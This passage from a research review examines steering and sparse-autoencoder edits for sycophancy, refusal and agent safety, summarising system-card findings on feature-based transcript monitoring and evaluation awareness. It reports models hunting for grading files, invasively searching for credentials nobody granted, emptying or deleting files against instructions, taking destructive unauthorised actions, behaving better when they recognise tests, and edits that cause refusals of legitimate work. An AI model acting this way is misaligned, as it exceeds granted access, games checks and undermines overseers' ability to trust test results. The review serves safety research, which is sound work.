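These results concern one steering vector, not SAE features. Buchan says that SAE features or other more refined methods might pass the same test.

Changing the prompt separated flattery from warranted agreement much better than the vector did. In a smaller experiment at half the main steering strength, Buchan compared the friendly prompt with a neutral one and with one that asked for an expert's honest assessment. The table shows how often the model agreed.

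| Prompt | Sycophantic topics, no edit | Sycophantic topics, edited | True facts, no edit | True facts, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual friend | 93.3% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Neutral | 5.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 70.0% |
| Expert | 1.7% | 1.7% | 100.0% | 93.3% |

The neutral prompt alone removed nearly all the sycophantic agreement and left agreement with the facts intact. Adding the vector to that prompt barely reduced sycophancy further, but it cut agreement with the facts by 30 points. The experiment had only three facts and ten answers for each, but a developer who applied this edit to every conversation could easily do the most damage in those with the least sycophancy to remove.

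*Playing Devil's Advocate* gives a more reassuring result for steering vectors in Qwen 3 32B. A vector built to reduce sycophancy lowered the rate of sycophantic answers from 84% by 20.9 percentage points, and one for the role of a sceptic lowered it by 18.1 points. In a separate check, the model gave the correct fact in response to all eight true claims and all eight false ones with either vector. Eight true claims are too few to rule out a problem of the size Buchan found, because a model that wrongly rejected 14% of true claims would get all eight right about 30% of the time. An AI grader also counted answers as correct if they contained the right fact, even when the model phrased them as disagreement.

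### Features that grow with flattery

Two further studies used SAEs to reduce sycophancy and compared the results with other methods. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) looked for features in Llama 3.1 8B that grow steadily stronger as an answer becomes more flattering. They had the model write a neutral answer, then rewrite it in three steps toward more sycophancy and three toward less. They kept a feature only if its average strength never fell from one step to the next in one of these directions. This should exclude features that distinguish extreme flattery from a neutral answer but do not follow the steps in between.

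A test on 50 prompts scored each method from 0 to 1 by how often the answers showed three signs of sycophancy (lower is better). Setting the sycophancy features to zero scored 0.33, the same as the better of two system prompts. A steering vector for the trait scored 0.43, and SAE features chosen from simple pairs of examples scored 0.45 or 0.47, depending on the edit.

The steady features did as well as a good prompt and apparently better than the other edits. Their lead over the steering vector is about two standard errors, assuming the reported spreads are standard deviations and the samples are independent. But their score of 0.33 was the best from ten versions of the method, which averaged 0.40. The comparison also has no score for the unedited model, so we can't tell how much sycophancy any of the methods removed.

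The features are mostly about lavish praise, like the sycophantic praise feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. Across the rewritten answers, their combined strength had a correlation of 0.75 with overt flattery. Its correlations with agreement with the user's beliefs and with failure to correct a mistake were both 0.03, no better than for random features. This is probably because flattery in the rewritten answers went from none to the maximum along the scale, while agreement with the user's beliefs rose only as far as the first flattering rewrite and then fell, and failure to correct a mistake was rare throughout.

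This is encouraging for anyone who only wants to remove flattery. Editing features that do not follow agreement might well leave warranted agreement alone, though Bohacek and colleagues did not test it. The edited model might also accept false claims as often as before, but with less flattery.

### Retraining a few neurons

O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (*A Few Bad Neurons*, 2026) used an SAE to decide which neurons to retrain. (This is Claire O'Brien, not the O'Brien of the Phi-3 Mini study.) They trained a linear probe on SAE features to recognise sycophancy, mapped the probe's weights back onto the model's neurons, and fine-tuned only the roughly 3% with the largest weights. The fine-tuned model runs without an SAE.

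The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B. The first three columns give the percentage of questions on which the model preferred the sycophantic answer, in sets about language research, philosophy and politics. The last two give scores for how far the model copies the user's position and how readily it accepts delusional statements. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | Language research | Philosophy | Politics | Copying the user | Accepting delusions |
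|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 98.59 | 98.71 | 74.20 | 4.25 | 3.00 |
| Fine-tuning on synthetic data | 98.60 | 98.73 | 74.59 | 5.22 | 3.55 |
| Retraining selected attention heads | 98.69 | 99.34 | 73.95 | 3.64 | 2.30 |
| Selected neurons, ordinary probe | 79.88 | 69.56 | 92.18 | 1.51 | 2.20 |
| Selected neurons, SAE probe | 83.36 | 60.81 | 86.13 | 1.80 | 3.43 |

The SAE version greatly reduced sycophancy on the philosophy questions, beating every baseline. It increased sycophancy on the political questions, though the paper's text describes this as a reduction too, and it made the model slightly more likely to accept delusions. Choosing neurons with an ordinary probe worked better than the SAE version on three of the five measures, but did even worse on the political questions.

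In the smaller Gemma 2 2B, the SAE version lowered the rates for language research and philosophy from about 90% to 50%. Each question had two options, so a model could score 50% either by ignoring the user's opinion or by always choosing the same letter. The paper does not report which happened.

The training data may also have made the model more likely to disagree with users in general. O'Brien and colleagues made the sycophantic prompts by adding a false belief to each question, then trained the model to answer correctly. This gives the model many examples of users who are wrong but does little to teach it when to agree with a user. Adding prompts in which the user's belief is true would be an easy way to guard against this.

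### Do refusal and sycophancy share features?

Li and colleagues found that steering vectors for sycophancy also tend to weaken refusals. If the two behaviours depended on different SAE features, an edit might change one without affecting the other. A 2026 online forum post reports a first look at this question in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, using LlamaScope, a public collection of SAEs trained on the base version.

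To study refusal, the author compared harmful requests with harmless ones. For sycophancy, the author compared questions the model could answer with the same questions followed by a claim that three other AIs had agreed on a wrong answer. At each layer, the author kept features whose directions resembled the average difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt, then estimated their effects with integrated gradients. This method averages the gradient over a gradual change in the activations, so it estimates the effects of large changes better than a gradient at one point.

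No feature appeared on both the refusal and sycophancy lists at any layer. Refusal features had their largest effects at layer 11, and sycophancy features had theirs around layer 18. This is consistent with the hope that SAE features can separate behaviours that steering vectors mix together.

The evidence is thin, though. The lists in the published table have at most nine features per layer, and at six of the eleven layers shown at least one list is empty, so no overlap was possible there. Features at different layers can also influence each other, which the search did not examine. The strongest sycophancy feature also responded to logical and mathematical notation, so turning it down might affect the model's reasoning. Most importantly, the author did not edit any features. Two behaviours can have separate lists of features and still change together when someone edits the features for one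 of them, and the author names this as the next thing to test.

### From flattery to harshness

An edit that stops a model from flattering users may also make it cold or needlessly critical, even if it still agrees with users who are right. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied how Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions. According to a later summary of their results, steering towards positive emotions such as happy, loving and calm was linked to sycophancy, and suppressing them reduced sycophancy but made the model harsher.

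These were directions for emotions in Claude, a closed model, rather than SAE features for flattery. The trade-off could still apply to the features that Bohacek and colleagues set to zero, because the strength of those features also correlated with positive sentiment (0.69). Removing them might take away ordinary warmth along with the exaggerated praise.

The benchmark behind both the Reddit results and the flattery scores would not detect this. It counts validation, indirect advice and acceptance of the user's framing as signs of sycophancy, so a rude answer that does none of these gets a perfect score. In the addressivity study, both edited chat models still validated posters more often than people did. This is some evidence that the models were not extremely harsh on average, but it does not show how they would treat someone who had done nothing wrong and needed a kind answer.

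## Claude Mythos Preview, 2026: features for risky actions that can cause or prevent them

In most of the experiments on sycophancy and refusal, researchers edited a model while it answered questions. In 2026 Anthropic used SAE features to study a model working as an agent, which runs commands and changes files by itself over many steps. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks published that April, describes features for unsafe code, manipulation and guilt. Turning one of these features either up or down prevented a risky action.

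Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview generally, largely because of its hacking skills, and gave access only to partners doing defensive security work. The researchers trained the SAE about two thirds of the way through the model, using a version saved during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They ran their analyses on various early versions, and Anthropic warns that the final model may behave differently.

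### Using features to flag training transcripts

During post-training the model practises on far more tasks than people could review. Anthropic used features to choose which transcripts to inspect, without editing anything. An automated pipeline compared contrasting examples to find features for a list of concerns, including deception, unsafe behaviour, cheating on tasks and distress. The researchers added features they had noticed while reading individual transcripts.

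The researchers recorded the highest strength that each feature reached on any token in each sampled transcript. They flagged the transcript if this value reached the 99th percentile of a reference set. At that threshold, each feature flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts, even if nothing is wrong. With 50 unrelated features, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would get at least one flag (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Related features tend to flag the same transcripts, which lowers that share, but a single token can still flag a very long transcript.

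Many flags were also uninteresting because a feature can respond to a topic without the matching behaviour. A deception feature may activate when the model reads an article about fraud or writes a story in which a character lies. Anthropic therefore had a Claude model sort the flagged transcripts into clusters and remove those in which the model was only reading or writing fiction about the concept. People then reviewed the most worrying remaining clusters.

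In one of the cases this process found, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched for files that showed how its work would be graded. In another, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active as it planned this. The result was a valid solution, so a check of the final output would probably have passed it. Anthropic worried that rewarding such an episode could teach the model to ignore restrictions in general, just as narrow bad advice causes emergent misalignment.

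These examples show that features can reveal problems that other checks might miss. But Anthropic does not report how many flagged transcripts contained a real problem, or how many problems went unflagged. The SAE also seems to lack a feature for at least one relevant concept. When the model deleted a test file against the spirit of its instructions, descriptions from a separate tool that puts activations into words repeatedly mentioned grading. The researchers found no SAE feature for grading, and suspect that the SAE was too small to have learned one.

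Anthropic sometimes fixed the training problems it found through this monitoring, but never used feature strengths directly as a training signal. That was probably wise, because when Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised harmful features during training, misalignment eventually came back.

### Two ways to stop a search for credentials

During internal use, a user asked Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit a signed result, but the model lacked the signing credentials. The model reported this, and the user replied that it had managed before. The model then used increasingly invasive methods to search for credentials that nobody had given it. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active on and off throughout, and strongest when the model proposed the most invasive step.

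If this feature drives the search, turning it up should make the search more likely. Anthropic tested this by steering with the feature at various positive and negative strengths and sampling many continuations. It used another language model to judge whether the search continued in each one.

Turning the feature down suppressed the search. The model did not consider the risky approach and worked on the task by ordinary means. Turning the feature up also strongly suppressed the search, but often because the model stopped, called the task unsafe and refused to continue. This happened at strengths well below those that made its output incoherent.

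In some other settings, moderate amplification made the bad action more common, but stronger amplification reversed the effect. Anthropic gives no figures for these settings. Such an effect is non-monotonic, meaning that it changes direction as the edit gets stronger.

Earlier results had suggested that the same feature could both cause and prevent bad behaviour. A general harm feature in Claude 3 Sonnet seemed to support refusal, and amplifying a hatred feature to 20 times its maximum produced self-condemnation as well as abuse. But those experiments did not measure one behaviour across a range of strengths. Given the Mythos Preview results, a researcher who tested only one strength might conclude that a feature causes a bad action if the push was moderate, or prevents it if the push was strong. Attribution would also miss this reversal.

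The two ways of stopping the search also have different drawbacks. Turning the feature up stops the whole task, and might make the model refuse legitimate programming work that only looks risky. Turning it down lets the model finish the task, which seems better in this episode, but might make the model worse at noticing unsafe code when it reviews a program. Anthropic does not report how either edit affects ordinary coding, and its detailed results come from a single transcript.

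### The idea of an act and disapproval of it

Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the idea of the risky act and disapproval of it. A small push makes the idea more prominent, so the model is more likely to act on it. A large push strengthens the disapproval enough to trigger guilt or refusal, which prevents the act.

A simple calculation shows how this could produce both patterns. Let *p* be the chance that the model takes up the risky idea, and *q* the chance that it then refuses. The rate of the bad action is

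$$a = p\,(1-q)$$

The table uses invented numbers.

| Feature strength | Takes up the idea (*p*) | Then refuses (*q*) | Takes the bad action (*a*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turned down | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Unedited | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| Turned up moderately | 80% | 20% | 64% |
| Turned up strongly | 95% | 95% | 5% |

Here the bad action becomes more common before it becomes rare. But if the unedited model already takes up the idea 95% of the time, turning the feature up mostly adds refusals. With the same values of *q*, the rate would fall from 95% to 76% and then to 5%. The credential search may have been such a case, since the researchers chose that transcript for its misbehavior.

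Anthropic's main evidence for the disapproval comes from emotion vectors, which are steering vectors built from stories about characters who feel a given emotion. The ten emotion vectors most similar to the "unsafe and risky code" feature were all for negative, agitated emotions, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". But the top three each had a cosine similarity of only 0.13 with the feature, so each accounts for under 2% of the feature direction's squared length. Random directions in 10,000 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.01, so the overlap is probably real. It doesn't show that this part of the feature causes the refusals, however. The ten vectors presumably also resemble one another, so they are not independent evidence.

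Researchers could test Anthropic's account by removing the negative-emotion part from the feature's direction and steering with the rest. If the account is right, strong amplification should then produce more of the risky action and fewer refusals. Steering with only the removed part should make the model more hesitant without making it consider the risky approach. Researchers could also amplify the whole feature while suppressing the model's refusal direction. The risky action should then keep increasing with steering strength instead of eventually falling.

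A control with random directions would also help, because any large change to the model's activations might disrupt a complicated search. Such disruption wouldn't easily explain why the model called the task unsafe, but it could explain part of the effect of turning the feature down. Anthropic reports no such control for this experiment.

### Calm makes destructive actions more likely

In a related experiment, Anthropic studied destructive actions, which are hard to reverse and not properly authorised by the user. The researchers took real transcripts from internal use, cut each one off just before such an action, and had an earlier version of the model continue from there. The problem was worse in that version than in the final model. They steered it with a large set of SAE features, emotion vectors and persona vectors (steering vectors for character traits).

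Three groups of vectors, all for emotions or personas, had reliable effects. Steering towards positive emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effects. Steering towards traits such as "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical" also reduced destructive actions.

Anthropic found the effect of positive emotions somewhat unexpected. It suspects that they push the model to act immediately, while negative emotions make it stop to think and so notice the risks. The pattern also appeared without steering. Just before destructive actions, positive emotion vectors were more active, and negative emotion and careful persona vectors less active, than in similar transcripts where the model paused to think. This is only a correlation, but it makes it more plausible that the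 model normally uses these representations when deciding whether to act.

Anthropic measured each effect as the rate under positive steering minus the rate under negative steering. This works for emotions, where the two directions had opposite effects, but it would hide the effect of a feature like "unsafe and risky code". If a bad action happens 80% of the time without an edit and 10% of the time with the feature turned either up or down, the difference is zero, even though each edit cuts the rate by 70 percentage points. If the researchers used this measure to screen the whole panel, they could have overlooked some powerful SAE features.

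Sofroniew and colleagues found a link between positive emotions and sycophancy, so suppressing these emotions might reduce both flattery and reckless actions. But besides making a model harsher, the edit could make an agent hesitate over harmless steps.

### A feature's effect can change during training

To find out where the bad actions came from, Anthropic compared the base model with the post-trained one. Each model continued transcripts cut off just before the original misbehaviour. Cheating on tasks and overeager behaviour were more common after post-training, while deception and destructive actions were modestly less common.

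The researchers could not trace these changes to particular features, partly because editing the same feature often had different effects at different stages of post-training. They also found no clear relationship between a feature's causal effect and how much its activation had risen or fallen. In some cases, a simple text search of the training data worked better, because it found examples that had rewarded very similar behaviour.

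Galichin and colleagues had already found that chat training changes which features respond to harmful requests. A change in causal effect is harder to notice, because a feature could respond to the same texts as before while affecting the model's behaviour differently. An edit that works on one version of a model may therefore fail on the next, even if the feature's label still fits.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an SAE that was trained on one snapshot of the model and worked about equally well on others, judging by its reconstruction error and sparsity. Yet the same edits, which targeted the model's awareness of being tested, caused considerably more bad behaviour in an early snapshot than in the final model.

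### Suppressing the signs of a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model may mention this in its answer or reasoning, or researchers may find signs of it only in its activations. Developers worry that a model could behave well in tests because it recognises them, and behave worse in real use.

Anthropic compared the strength of Sonnet 4.5's features early in post-training and at the end. On tests designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, the features that strengthened most included ones for fictional content, machine-generated text and "fake or suspicious content". The researchers then steered against ten SAE features and four steering vectors, one at a time. One of the vectors was the difference between a prompt about a test and one about a conversation.

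The main test had 100 artificial scenarios. Without an edit, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it was being tested in over 80% of them and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made it mention tests less often. Some of these edits also made it misbehave, in at most 8% to 9% of scenarios. Equally large pushes against ten random SAE features caused no misbehavior, which is strong evidence that the result was not just due to general disturbance of the model.

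The edits raised the rate of bad actions from zero to a few percent in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but the rate stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. On the main test, the older Claude Sonnet 4 had a rate of about 11% without any edit. Sonnet 4.5 stayed below that even with the most harmful edit, so recognising tests seems to explain only part of the newer model's improvement.

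It's also unclear whether these edits removed only awareness of the test. The "fake or suspicious content" feature promotes words such as "fraud", so it may also help the model recognise real deception, and suppressing it could make the model more gullible in general. In longer simulated conversations, the edited model mostly went along with harmful instructions instead of pursuing bad goals of its own, which fits this explanation. Anthropic considers it unlikely that its features directly represent good or bad behaviour, but can't rule it out.

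Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 raises a similar possibility, that suspecting a test is part of how the model recognises attempts at misuse. Suppressing one of four steering vectors for evaluation awareness made the model cooperate more with misuse. Sycophancy scores stayed near zero whichever vector the researchers suppressed. That is mildly reassuring, but suppression did not remove all awareness. On a blackmail test, the model almost stopped mentioning that it was being tested, but a tool that interprets activations still detected fairly high rates of unspoken awareness.

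The results for Mythos Preview were similar. The model showed awareness of being tested in 7.6% of its turns in simulated audits, usually without saying so, compared with about 0.3% in real coding sessions at Anthropic. Another 9.4% of the audit turns were ambiguous. Suppressing three steering vectors in an early version moderately increased bad behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse, but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. Unlike some of the Sonnet 4.5 edits, these did not use SAE features.

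### Why this complicates testing an edited model

An edit can change a test score by changing the behaviour it targets, or by changing how often the model recognises the test. Suppose that a model recognises a share *r* of test scenarios and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves at rate *m* in the others. Its measured rate of bad behaviour is

$$s = (1-r)\,m$$

If *r* is 80% and *m* is 10%, the test shows 2% bad behaviour. An edit that halved *m* to 5% but lowered *r* to 20% would double the measured rate to 4%. An edit that left *m* at 10% but raised *r* to 95% would lower the measured rate to 0.5%. The second edit would look much better on the test. But in real use, where the model has no test to recognise, the first edit would halve bad behaviour and the second would not change it.

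This could easily happen with safety features, because someone trying to prevent scams or fabricated claims might well edit a feature for fraud or fakery. In Sonnet 4.5, such a feature affected both how often the model mentioned a test and how well it behaved. Researchers should therefore measure evaluation awareness before and after an edit, as well as the behaviour they want to change.

More realistic tests also help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 compares several kinds of simulated audit with real coding sessions. Linear probes could distinguish real sessions from fully invented scenarios, but not from scenarios built out of real sessions. When the researchers asked the model itself to rate how realistic each transcript was, it did better on the scenarios built from real sessions. It failed on invented scenarios that ran in a real coding environment, so how realistic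 a test looks can depend on the measure used.

Anthropic's later monitoring relies less on SAE features. The June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes running trained probes on every transcript during most of post-training. A tool called a natural language autoencoder then turned activations into short written descriptions, which Anthropic warns can be wrong. The researchers also steered Mythos 5 against awareness of being graded, which changed how it communicated in coding tasks.

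Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 describes reading the model's activations but reports no feature edits in that analysis. In some transcripts, mostly from an early snapshot, descriptions of the activations suggested that the model judged its environment to be fake and then took an unauthorised action. Anthropic also now measures how often a model does something dangerous after concluding that its situation isn't real, and Mythos 5.1 did this much less than Mythos 5.

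In cases like these, recognising a test does not improve the model's behaviour and may worsen it. The formula above assumes perfect behaviour whenever the model recognises a test, so it would be wrong here. An edit that made the model less likely to suspect a test could improve or worsen its score, depending on whether suspicion had been making it more reckless or more cautious.

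## Can an edit's effects be predicted without testing the edited model?

An SAE can have millions of features, and a developer can edit each one at many strengths and in many combinations. Nobody can test all these edits, so predicting their effects from properties of the features would save a lot of work. In a test of 29 features, Anthropic found that labels did not predict some important side effects. Later studies measured how well labels and other feature properties predict an edit's effects.

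### Do SAEs with clearer features steer better?

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026; not the Wang of the OpenAI study) tested whether SAEs with more interpretable features are also better for steering. They trained and compared 90 SAEs, 30 for each of three open models, using five training methods and six levels of sparsity.

To score interpretability, a language model described a feature from example texts and then used the description to predict which new texts would activate it. The score is the share of correct predictions. To score steering, the researchers turned a feature up and had a language model rate the answers from 0 to 2 for including the concept (*C*), following the instruction (*I*) and fluency (*F*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

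$$S = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but a zero on any rating makes the whole score zero. So a fluent, helpful answer gets no credit if it never mentions the concept.

Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they agree on every pair, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For the 90 SAEs, τ between interpretability and steering performance was 0.298. Ignoring ties, the SAE with more interpretable features was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship was stronger (0.54) among SAEs with about 50 active features per token, and there was no clear relationship among the least sparse ones.

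Many features hardly steer at all, which could have hidden a stronger relationship. The researchers therefore kept only the features that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence in its most likely next token. In Gemma 2 9B this raised the average steering score from 0.142 to 0.289, while selecting by Arad and colleagues' output score raised it to 0.255. But among the features the researchers kept, τ fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Across the three models, the average gain over the output score is about 30%. The paper reports 52.52% because it subtracts one method's percentage improvement over unselected features from the other's.

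The comparison ranks whole SAEs, so it can't show whether a well-labelled feature steers better than a badly labelled one in the same SAE. The confidence measure also isn't quite a forecast, because it requires running the edited model, and Wang and colleagues used steering scores to choose which group of features to keep.

### Labels that hold at one strength

Researchers usually check a feature's label by steering that one feature at one strength. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports that testing other strengths and combinations of features led to different conclusions about what the features do.

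One feature in the small model Qwen3-1.7B is labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because it is most active in answers where the model denies having thoughts or emotions. The unedited model gave a disclaimer 87.5% of the time when asked questions such as whether it was sentient. Turning the feature up moderately cut that rate to 34.4%, and turning it up strongly cut it to zero, although someone going by the label would expect the rate to stay high. After the moderate increase, the model often described itself as deep in contemplation. Turning the feature down also reduced disclaimers, so the effect was non-monotonic, like that of the risky-code feature in Claude Mythos Preview.

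Most of those contemplative answers repeated phrases, and only 12 of 96 passed a check for repetition and varied vocabulary. Turning down a similar feature in Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner result, with almost 89% of answers passing the check. The edit cut disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1%, as the feature's label would predict. It also made the model speak as "we" in every answer, up from 5.6%, which nobody could have predicted from the label.

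The effects of combining edits were also hard to predict. Suppressing any one of three Qwen features left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed all three at the same setting, 7 of 72 answers contained meaningless codes, such as "Vc. 100+" in a recipe for tomato soup. Five other sets of three features produced no such codes in 360 answers, though suppressing them did other damage. Suppressing three features makes a larger total change than suppressing one, which explains part of the effect. Still, many of the edits against misalignment, sycophancy and weapons knowledge changed several features together, so testing each feature separately could miss this kind of damage.

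The direction of an edit also mattered, not only its size. In all three models tested, pushes along feature directions damaged performance on unrelated tasks in ways that equally large pushes in random directions mostly did not. In Llama 3.1 8B, strongly suppressing one feature made 12.5% of answers to ordinary requests break down, while random pushes of similar size broke none. The Phi-3 Mini experiment did not include random pushes for comparison, so the size of its edits may not fully explain the drop in benchmark scores.

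The study also casts doubt on common coherence checks, which look for very short answers and looping words, because they found no breakdown in some settings where the vocabulary was only about a third as varied as normal. It is unknown how often labels fail in this way. A search of 50 Qwen features found no further clean example, but it was unlikely to find one because Qwen's text was already repetitive when the edits were strong enough to change its style.

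### Forecasting side effects from statistics

In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tried to predict the side effects of edits before making them, using 300 features in each of four models, from Pythia 70M to Llama 3.1 8B. Each edit added a feature's direction to the activation on the last token of a text.

The first measure, stability, is how consistently an edit changes the next-token logits from one text to another. If Δ_i is the change on text *i* and Δ̄ is the average change over *n* texts, stability is

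$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\cos(\Delta_i,\bar\Delta)\right|$$

A signed version drops the absolute value, so opposite effects lower the score. The second measure, collateral spread, is the number of features in a later layer that change by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in the logits. If two edits each change the logits by 10 units, and one changes two later features by more than 0.05 while the other changes eight, their spreads are 0.2 and 0.8.

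Before making any edit, Duan computed several statistics for each feature, including how close its direction lies to other features' directions, which features tend to be active alongside it, and how strongly its direction would affect the logits if later layers did nothing. Duan then fit a simple regression on some features and used it to predict the results of editing the rest. The table gives the rank correlations between predicted and measured values, then compares new groups of features that the regression had predicted to be "clean" or "messy".

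| Model | Correlation, signed stability | Correlation, later features changed | Stability, clean vs messy | Spread, clean vs messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.610 vs 0.538 | 3.49 vs 4.01 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.879 vs 0.803 | 0.68 vs 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.174 vs 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433 vs 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.220 vs 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209 vs 0.281 |

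These forecasts are much better than chance, but the practical gains are modest. In Llama, the features predicted to be clean had about a quarter less spread than the messy ones but were no more stable. In Gemma, the regression could not predict the unsigned version of stability (a correlation of 0.03).

The best single predictor of how many later features would change also differed between models. In GPT-2 it was how crowded a feature's direction was, and in Llama it was the direct effect on the logits. Switching to an SAE with four times as many features for the same Llama model changed which side effect the screening reduced. A developer would therefore have to measure a few hundred edits on each new model before forecasting the effects of others.

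Spread counts changes in other features on Wikipedia text, so steering a feature with low spread could still make a model more sycophantic or less willing to refuse. The main experiments also used a single, fairly small steering strength. When Duan doubled it in GPT-2, the advantage in spread shrank, which is discouraging because the edits that change refusals are often much larger.

How strong an edit needs to be is also partly predictable. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest push along each feature that raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. Features with many close neighbours tended to need smaller pushes, with a rank correlation of −0.55 at one layer of Gemma 2 9B. The relationship was weaker in the deepest layers. In Qwen3 8B, having many close neighbours helped predict only whether a feature reached the target, and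 the relationship was reversed. At best, the method roughly ranked features by the strength they needed but did not predict that strength.

Steering along a crowded direction also moves the neighbouring features, and Khan and colleagues suggest that it works better when those neighbours also promote refusal. If so, the easiest features to steer may also have the most side effects. Duan's results for GPT-2 fit this, since more crowded features tended to disturb more later features (a correlation of 0.47). Khan and colleagues left side effects to future work.

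### The same edit on different prompts

One reason for the low stability scores is that the rest of the model responds to an edit differently in each context. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Gemma 2 2B using a method called Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis, removing the same feature in up to 64 contexts and comparing the resulting changes in the logits. The edit always changes the model's activations along the feature's direction, but later layers combine that change with information from the rest of the text, so the same edit can raise the probability of different words in different contexts.

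Across three SAEs, 10,632 features helped link cities to countries and had enough data to analyse. Only 25 of these changed the logits in one consistent direction. Depending on the SAE, 14% to 36% had effects with some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions. Most of the rest had no clear pattern. For example, the researchers suggest that removing a feature for France might make "Japan" more likely in one sentence and "Spanish" in another.

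Features for operations within the prompt, such as copying an earlier word, were no more consistent. Only 3 of 239 had a single direction, which makes sense because copying "apple" and copying "car" require different outputs. Still, removing nine of these features together cut accuracy on a word-matching task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing other, similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average.

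A feature can therefore have one consistent function without always favouring the same words. A flattery feature may work like this, since the right compliment depends on what the user has written. Its effect on behaviour could then be easier to predict than its effect on the logits. The 25 shows that a few example prompts are a poor guide to what an edit will do elsewhere, but it is not a count of useful features. Hoang and colleagues do not claim that the patterns they found hold for every possible prompt.

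### A good detector that gave poor control

*Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (Vicentino, ICML 2026) shows that a feature can detect a property well and still be useless for controlling it. Vicentino looked for a feature in Qwen3.6-27B that indicates whether the model knows about the person or thing in a question. The best one had an AUROC of 0.814, meaning it correctly ranked about four in five pairs of known and unknown names. A plain linear probe scored 0.887, but the difference was not statistically significant.

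If the model used this feature to decide when to answer, editing it should have changed how well its refusals matched what it knew, but steering with this feature alone did not.

Removing 200 features together had an effect 4 to 8 standard deviations larger than removing random sets of the same size, which is a success by the usual standard. Only an audit of the answers showed that the edit made the model invent more. On questions about things the model was supposed to know, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77% and correct ones fell from 8% to zero. The remaining answers, presumably mostly refusals, fell from 30% to 23%, so someone who counted only refusals might have thought the model had become less needlessly cautious.

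### AxBench and the replies

Researchers also dispute whether SAE features steer well at all. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods on two Gemma 2 models, testing both steering and concept detection. Prompting was the best way to bring a concept into the answers, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs were not competitive on either test.

Arad and colleagues replied that the wrong features were being chosen, because many features that respond to a concept have little useful effect on the output. Computing their output score takes only one run of the edited model and no examples of the concept. Selecting features by this score improved steering considerably, though prompting still scored higher. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* likewise reports that choosing the features most correlated with a behaviour is not the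 best way to steer it.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) changed both the labels and the strengths. AxBench had used existing labels from Neuronpedia, a public website for SAE features. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used posts from Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions by topic. They matched each tag to features that were active on posts with that tag and rarely active on others, then kept the 50 best matches and chose a separate strength for each. On several forums, SAE steering then did about as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. It still did worse than prompting.

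A wrong label can make a powerful feature look useless, because the judge looks only for the labelled concept. A badly chosen strength can do the same. Suppose one feature works at a strength of 150 and ruins the text above 250, while another needs 400. At a shared strength of 275, the first would ruin the text and the second would have little effect. According to Jørgensen and Hansen, AxBench used one strength for all features.

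Wang and colleagues describe the AxBench procedure differently, with a separate strength for each concept. When they followed it, unselected features still scored only 0.13 to 0.17 out of 2. The choice of features and labels therefore probably explains more of the disagreement than strength does, although they tried only six strengths and used five instructions to choose among them.

AxBench estimates how well a typical labelled feature works, while the replies to it show what the better features can do. A safety developer can't always use those better features, because they may not cover the behaviour that needs controlling. For example, the best 50 might be about baseball and cooking when the developer needs to control fraud.

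These methods still require testing the edited model. Computing the output score involves running it, and Jørgensen and Hansen generated 400 answers per feature to choose its strength, 20 at each of 20 strengths. They defend SAEs but describe feature steering as "controlled damage", which they think makes it less useful in production.

### What 300 passed prompts can show

Forecasts can narrow down the candidates, but the developer still has to test the edited model, and even a perfect result leaves some uncertainty. Suppose the model fails on a share *p* of the prompts from some source. The chance that it passes *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that would still give a perfect result 5% of the time, set this equal to 0.05:

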